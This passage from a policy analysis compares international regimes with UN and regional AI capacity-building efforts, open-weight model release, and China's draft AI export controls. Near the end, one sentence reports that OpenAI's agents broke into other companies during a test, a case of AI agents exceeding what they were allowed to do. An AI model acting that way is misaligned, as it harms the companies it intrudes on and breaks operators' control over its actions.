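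The dispute goes back to COVID-19, when countries in the Global South shared samples quickly but were among the last to get vaccines. African governments have proposed a system in which each country or region keeps control of its samples and data, and a manufacturer gets access only after signing a contract with WHO to share the benefits. The EU would connect existing laboratories and databases and offer several routes to access. Buder (*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, 2026) notes that both plans include legally binding contracts. They differ on who holds the data and when a company's obligations begin.

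The EU and other industrialised countries worry that full obligations at the earliest stage of research would slow the work and encourage companies to bypass the system. A company may be able to find a pathogen's genetic sequence elsewhere, much as a government can download an open-weight AI model without accepting a safety condition. According to Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, Pakistan replied that finding a sequence is not the same as having lawful and traceable access to it. Algeria, speaking for the African group, said that a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience" would not earn the trust of the countries providing samples.

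Governments missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and set a new one for May 2027. After the eighth round in September, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that some delegations saw no reason to rush, although an Ebola outbreak was spreading fast in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The ninth round ended on 13 November without agreement, but its Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Three more rounds are due between January and March 2027.

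Postponing the annex got the agreement adopted, but it also gave each side a way to block the rest. EU negotiator Americo Zampetti complained that the annex was holding the whole agreement "hostage". This helps the countries that supply samples, because rich countries can't bring the agreement into force and then ignore the vaccines. The UN's AI texts give neither side this leverage, since the promises of help and the language on safety are both voluntary.

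### What four cases can show

| Regime | Rule agreed | Help delivered | Later deepening | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Binding ban without verification, 1972 | Uneven; each state decides what it owes | No verification | 54 so far |
| Cybersecurity | Eleven voluntary norms, 2015 | Training and advice, under common principles since 2021 | Permanent forum, but no binding rule | 10 to the forum |
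| Climate | General aims, 1992 | $100 billion a year, two years late | Binding cuts for rich countries, then national targets for all | 5 to Kyoto, 23 to Paris |
| Pandemics | Agreement adopted in 2025, not in force | None under the agreement; separate grants | None yet | 1.5 so far |

Spillover theory fits these four cases poorly. Help may have contributed to deeper rules in one case, where governments had promised much of the money but not yet paid it. In two others, biological weapons and pandemics, the terms of the help became part of the dispute and probably delayed a rule. In cybersecurity, capacity-building seems to have had little effect on the legal argument.

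However, one success in four is weak evidence against spillover. Even if cooperation on help led to a deeper rule half the time, four independent cases would produce at most one success about 31% of the time. These four cases are also not independent, because the same American administration rejected both the biological weapons protocol and Kyoto in 2001. A different result in the 2000 presidential election might have changed two of the four outcomes.

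The choice of cases also biases this section against finding spillover. It covers only regimes whose hardest rules stayed in dispute, so it excludes any where help quickly settled them. The ozone regime is in a different group for that reason, because its governments moved from joint research to binding cuts in two years. No one can observe what would have happened without the help, either. Developing countries might have refused the Paris Agreement without the offer of money, or they might have accepted it anyway because of heatwaves and cheaper solar power.

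The time these regimes took is a more serious warning for AI. The shortest wait for a stronger rule in the table was Kyoto's five years, and even that would be long for AI. At the pace cited by the UN's scientific panel on AI, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete would double eight to fifteen times in five years. Kyoto then took a little over seven more years to enter into force.

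Scheduling explains some of the slowness. Governments spread the biological weapons group's 60 days of meetings over four years, though they would fit into twelve working weeks. Governments need some time between meetings to consult at home, but hardly that much. More meetings might not be enough, since Guthrie observes in CBW Events that negotiators make their final compromises only when time is very short. An early deadline could help more than extra days if governments can't extend it, as they did the deadline for the pandemic annex.

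Rules also have to change after governments adopt them. The chair of the biological weapons group has warned that the 2027 review conference may need to put some decisions into effect immediately, or they could wait until the next conference in 2032. An AI agreement with five-year reviews would have the same problem. Its members could let an annual meeting or a technical body adjust the rules between reviews, but biological weapons negotiators are still arguing about whether to give their own annual meeting that power.

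## Whether AI capacity-building delivers, and what it does to risk

Rich countries delivered their promised climate money two years late. AI capacity-building is at an earlier stage. Governments and UN bodies have announced a lot of it, paid for some and published little evidence of the results. Its effect on safety depends on the kind of help, since training procurement officials affects risk very differently from releasing a powerful model that anyone can download.

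### Announcements and money

The largest sums announced are the least certain. In April 2025, the Global AI Summit on Africa resolved to create a $60 billion fund. The UN Secretary-General reviewed such announcements that July and found that several had no clearly identified source of money. Even if the African fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing from the programmes announced by then.

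UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI that would start with $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, it would help the least-equipped countries get some computing power in universities or ministries, a few pilot projects and the beginnings of regulation. In a February 2026 speech, Guterres set the target at $3 billion. If donors gave all of it, and the fund spent it only on those 48 countries over four years, each would get about $16 million a year. That would pay for a lot of training, or for about 500 advanced chips at 2025 prices, with nothing left for electricity or staff.

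There is little sign of the money so far. In July 2026 Guterres was still promising to present recommendations for the fund, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks this part of the Global Digital Compact, marks a financing milestone as complete because the Secretary-General submitted the report on how to raise the money. It is a bad time to ask for voluntary contributions. *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process* (Franczak and Abrar, 2026) describes record unpaid UN dues and a sharp fall in foreign aid.

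One of the Secretary-General's suggestions is that large technology platforms voluntarily donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions, which would raise $100 million to $500 million for every $1 trillion in these transactions. This funding would not depend on aid budgets, but a company could stop donating at any time.

The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative in February 2026. Eight months later, a delegation went to the bank's headquarters to move it "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026). *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the initiative will start with five countries and that the partners still aim to raise the money.

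China's offer of 5,000 training places is more definite. Caixin Global reports that it covers five years, or 1,000 places a year. If only the other 28 original signatories of China's AI organisation shared them, each would get about 36 a year. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reports that Morocco alone aims to train and certify 200,000 people by 2030. Still, 36 well-chosen officials a year could transform a small regulator. China also promised to deploy its AI weather-warning system in 30 countries. That promise would be easier to evaluate, because anyone can check whether warnings arrive sooner.

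Formal membership of the UN's capacity-building network has grown quickly. Fourteen countries had nominated institutions by February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. Fudan University reports that the network formally began in Geneva on 5 July with members from 19 countries and organisations. Centres in China, India and Senegal led the preparations, and Germany was among those that signed. The members plan a common curriculum and wider access to open data and computing. Because they can contribute existing staff and courses, the network needs less new money than a fund would, but it is also harder to tell what the network has added.

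Shared computing still consists mostly of plans and research projects. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) cites Brazil's national AI plan, which supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, and an African scheme that prices its services in local currencies. At a 2025 session of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), speakers proposed a "Gavi for AI", named after the alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. According to the IGF's *Bridging the Compute Divide A Global Alliance for AI* (2025), one group would manage the money, another would decide what to buy and a third would allocate it. Computing would be harder to allocate than vaccines because a clinic uses each dose once, while a computing centre has to choose among users every day. The regional chip pools proposed at Bridgetown would face the same problem.

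### The missing evaluations

According to the Secretary-General's financing report, Germany's development agency trains officials in AI governance through a five-module course, and "over 87 per cent of graduates" had implemented national AI strategies within 18 months. The report presents this as proof that the training works, but it doesn't give the number of graduates, a comparison group or a definition of "implemented". A national strategy is the work of a whole government, so ten graduates from one ministry could count as ten successes for the same strategy. Governments that send officials on such a course may well have been writing a strategy already.

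The evidence is better for particular tools. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports that the UN's scientific panel finds documented benefits from AI applications built for specific tasks in health and farming. These benefits are a good reason to fund more such tools, but they don't show that a training programme enables a country to build or choose them. Usage figures don't show this either. Boechat reports that 16.2% of working-age people in the Global South used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 28.8% in the Global North. The gap is a useful baseline, but cheaper phones and free chatbots may narrow it whatever donors do.

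The Secretary-General wants the proposed fund to publish annual results, commission independent evaluations and tie some grants to agreed targets. The choice of target will matter a lot, because a government can easily produce a strategy document or a course attendance list. It would be more informative to give officials an AI system with deliberate faults and see whether those who took the course find more of the faults than colleagues still on the waiting list. Donors could do this cheaply whenever a course has more applicants than places.

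### What each kind of help does to risk

| Kind of help | Who gains most | Risk that falls | Risk that may rise | Does safe provision need a shared rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Workers, companies and ministries | Harm from careless use | Skilled misuse by a few trainees | Rarely |
| Computing power | Researchers and local developers | Dependence on foreign cloud companies | Unsupervised training of dangerous models | Above a certain size |
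| Access through a provider | People with a connection who can afford it | Misuse, if the provider monitors use | Sudden loss of access, or pressure from the supplier | Mainly to protect users |
| Open-weight models | Developers who can adapt them | Dependence on one supplier | Misuse that nobody can switch off | Yes, for the most capable |
| Oversight capacity | Patients, citizens and regulators | Faulty systems, fraud and slow response to incidents | False confidence in a weak test | No, though common methods help |

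Fuhrmann found that even training nuclear scientists raised the likelihood of a weapons programme, which suggests that teaching skills can add to risk. This concern applies only weakly to ordinary AI courses, because anyone with an internet connection can learn most of the same material. It applies more to specialised courses, such as those on breaking into computer networks, where a donor should care who enrols.

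With computing power, the amount matters most. Suppose a regional centre has 1,000 advanced chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what a leading chip of 2023 managed in training. The centre would need about eight years to complete the 10²⁶ operations at which California's law starts to apply. For now, a centre of this size is much better suited to adapting existing models than to building a frontier model. But if developers needed only a fifth as much computing power each year for the same result, the centre could match that eight-year training run in 19 months after one year of such progress, and in under four months after two. A centre that is harmless when it opens may therefore need rules on large training runs before its chips wear out. Trager and colleagues propose licensing data centres at about this size.

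When users access AI through a provider, the provider can correct a fault for all of them at once. The same control also lets a government or company cut off a user such as a hospital. Users of Anthropic's models lost access this way during the 18-day suspension in June. For this kind of capacity-building, the most useful shared rule would limit when suppliers may withdraw access.

### Open-weight models as aid

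Open-weight models solve the problem of dependence because a ministry can run one on its own machines, keep patients' records in the country and go on using it after a quarrel with the supplier. It can also improve the model. According to Xinhua, the UN's scientific panel says that countries can adapt language models at modest cost with open models, rented computing power and carefully chosen local data, and that data gets the least investment even though it has the highest reuse value. This is a strong argument for open models as development aid, because a good set of Swahili medical records or Quechua speech can improve each new model.

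Nobody can recall an AI model once people have downloaded it. If a model turns out to give dangerous advice about pathogens, the developer can release a safer version, but the people who most want the dangerous one will keep it.

How much danger an open model adds depends on what people can already download. Publishing a model weaker than those adds little danger, and it may help a clinic that needs a small model in its own language. Publishing the first open model that can guide a novice through making a weapon would add much more danger. Waiting is also easier to correct than releasing. If a developer holds a model back for six months and it turns out to be safe, users lose six months of benefits, whereas the mistake of releasing a dangerous model lasts as long as the model is useful.

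Caution about releasing models has drawbacks for developing countries, though. While a model is closed, its owner decides who may use it, and a long delay would preserve the advantage of countries that already have access. Useful and dangerous models may also become harder to separate, since a system capable enough in biology to help a hospital laboratory might help an attacker too. A rule on release would need to be narrow, with public criteria and a deadline for each decision. It would also need to cover every country whose companies can build such models.

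The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) tried to combine wide access to AI with safeguards. It asked governments at the New Delhi summit to commit to open-weight models, and proposed that India's supercomputing centres offer computing credits to partner countries. It also called for "responsible openness", including open licences with safeguards. Licences can influence companies and universities, but they won't stop someone who is already planning a crime, so safeguards for the most capable models have to be in place before release.

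### China's draft export controls

Open models are an important part of what China offers developing countries, and Guterres praised them at the launch of China's AI organisation in July. But on 16 October 2026, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. Consultation closed on 15 November, and exporters have to register certain transfers until the final rules appear.

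The draft sets thresholds that China's earlier AI rules lacked. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article (荣, 2026), it would restrict exports of a model's core technology if the model met any one of three tests: at least 10²⁶ operations in training, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the ten most capable models in the world. California's law uses the same training threshold, but to require developers to publish safety information rather than to restrict exports.

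If the restrictions aimed only to prevent misuse, exempting open models would be backwards. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters, but 荣 expects their open versions to be exempt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranks in the top ten, would also be exempt because its developer has published it in full. ERNIE 5.0, a closed model similar in size to the first two, would be restricted. A Chinese company might therefore need permission to install a closed model on one known hospital's computers, while anyone could download an open one.

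It makes more sense if Beijing also wants to keep valuable technology from rivals. 荣 traces the controls partly to Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion before Chinese authorities blocked the deal. The commerce ministry also cited misuse as one reason for the controls, mentioning systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes an outright ban on exporting the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data.

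So the draft is good evidence that a leading promoter of open access also sees limits to it, but weaker evidence that China shares Western fears about open weights. The ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that officials could review some future models before companies publish them. Reuters had reported in July that Chinese authorities were discussing limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Developing countries that plan around a steady supply of free Chinese models have no say in whether that supply continues.

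### Where help and safety coincide

Help with building oversight capacity is the easiest kind to defend on both grounds. A ministry that can test a diagnostic tool gets better medicine for its money and protects its patients, and neither benefit requires a treaty. Donors have given this kind of help less attention. At the UN's Global Dialogue in July, Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab, a research group in India, called the lack of oversight capacity "one of the least-discussed AI divides", according to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*.

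Creating an office to oversee AI doesn't ensure that a government assesses the risks of the systems it uses. Boechat cites OECD figures showing that 83% of member countries have bodies responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before the government uses a system. These are mostly rich countries, so a lack of money or expertise can't fully explain the gap, and some governments that could assess risks have chosen not to require it.

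Aneja's group helped launch the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI in New Delhi in February 2026, with partners in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) describes its first five projects. The members will build tests of AI in several languages, classify harms to women so people can report them consistently, and write guidance for government buyers. They will also develop evaluation methods, starting with AI's effects on jobs, and study whether AI tools give doctors what they need.

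Some of these failures are hard for developers in California to notice. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation explained at the launch that some speakers of local languages describe a pregnant woman's waters breaking with words that translate literally as "thrown away water". A chatbot that took the phrase literally could miss an emergency. A test written by native speakers would reveal this mistake, and a hospital could use the result without having a view on superintelligence.

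The network has two limits. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft asked how such careful local work could cover thousands of languages and keep up with changing models. Amir Banifatemi of the consultancy Cognizant observed that "there is no penalty of not being safe". The network can publish a bad result, but only a government can refuse to buy the product or fine the company, so the guidance for buyers may turn out to be the network's most important project.

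The ASEAN AI Safety Network, by contrast, starts with governments. Malaysia's minister, Gobind Singh Deo, wants it to keep enough expertise in the region to anticipate the risks of the next generation of AI as well as deal with today's fraud and deepfakes. At the same discussion, reported by Digital Watch, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, compared AI safety to deciding how far behind an Airbus A380 other aircraft should fly. Regulators had to study the turbulence under different conditions to set that distance. Few Southeast Asian governments could do similar work on AI agents on their own. Singapore also belongs to the international network of testing institutes, so it could pass methods between the two networks.

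Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) go further and argue in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* that safety work speeds up adoption. They give the example of M-PESA, Kenya's mobile money service, which people trusted partly because it was secure. To show what can happen when planners ignore local risks, they cite the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never operated. They also point to a 2022 ransomware attack on more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies, which cost the country about 2.4% of its annual GDP.

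The argument is plausible, but these examples are hand-picked. M-PESA was also cheap and convenient, and plenty of insecure products have spread quickly. One of the article's figures is wrong, because cybercrime can't have cost African countries both $4.12 billion and 10% of their GDP in 2021, when the continent's economy was worth more than $2 trillion. The Costa Rican case is the most persuasive, because the country that skimped on security suffered the consequences. Safety and adoption go together when the buyer is harmed by a failure. A company that could gain a lead by training a risky model has less reason to be careful, since most of the harm would fall on other people.

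### What testing at home cannot change

A country that can test the models it uses has no control over how frontier AI is trained elsewhere. Suppose Kenya's health ministry evaluates a foreign model, finds that it gives dangerous advice in Swahili and refuses to buy it. The refusal makes Kenyan patients safer, and the developer may fix the fault if it wants the contract. But the ministry has learned little about how the company secures the model, what the model does inside the laboratory or whether the company's next model will obey its operators. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies during a test, so no customer's evaluation would have prevented the break-ins.

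Limited access to models is a further obstacle. According to The Next Web (2026), the UN panel warns that poorer countries may be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they depend on. Training fixes only part of this problem, because an expert who can reach a model only through a chat window can't examine its parameters or training data, and the provider can change the model after a test. Open-weight models are easier to inspect, but only after the developer has released them.

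A group of health ministries could require a developer, as a condition of sale, to show them the results of independent tests done during training and to warn them before changing the model. Officials would need oversight capacity to judge what they received, so building that capacity can influence how developers abroad behave. The influence depends on how much the developer wants the ministries' business, and it covers only the models they buy. A company could accept every condition for its hospital product while training a far more powerful model for its own use, and only the government where it operates, or an agreement that binds that government, could make it stop.
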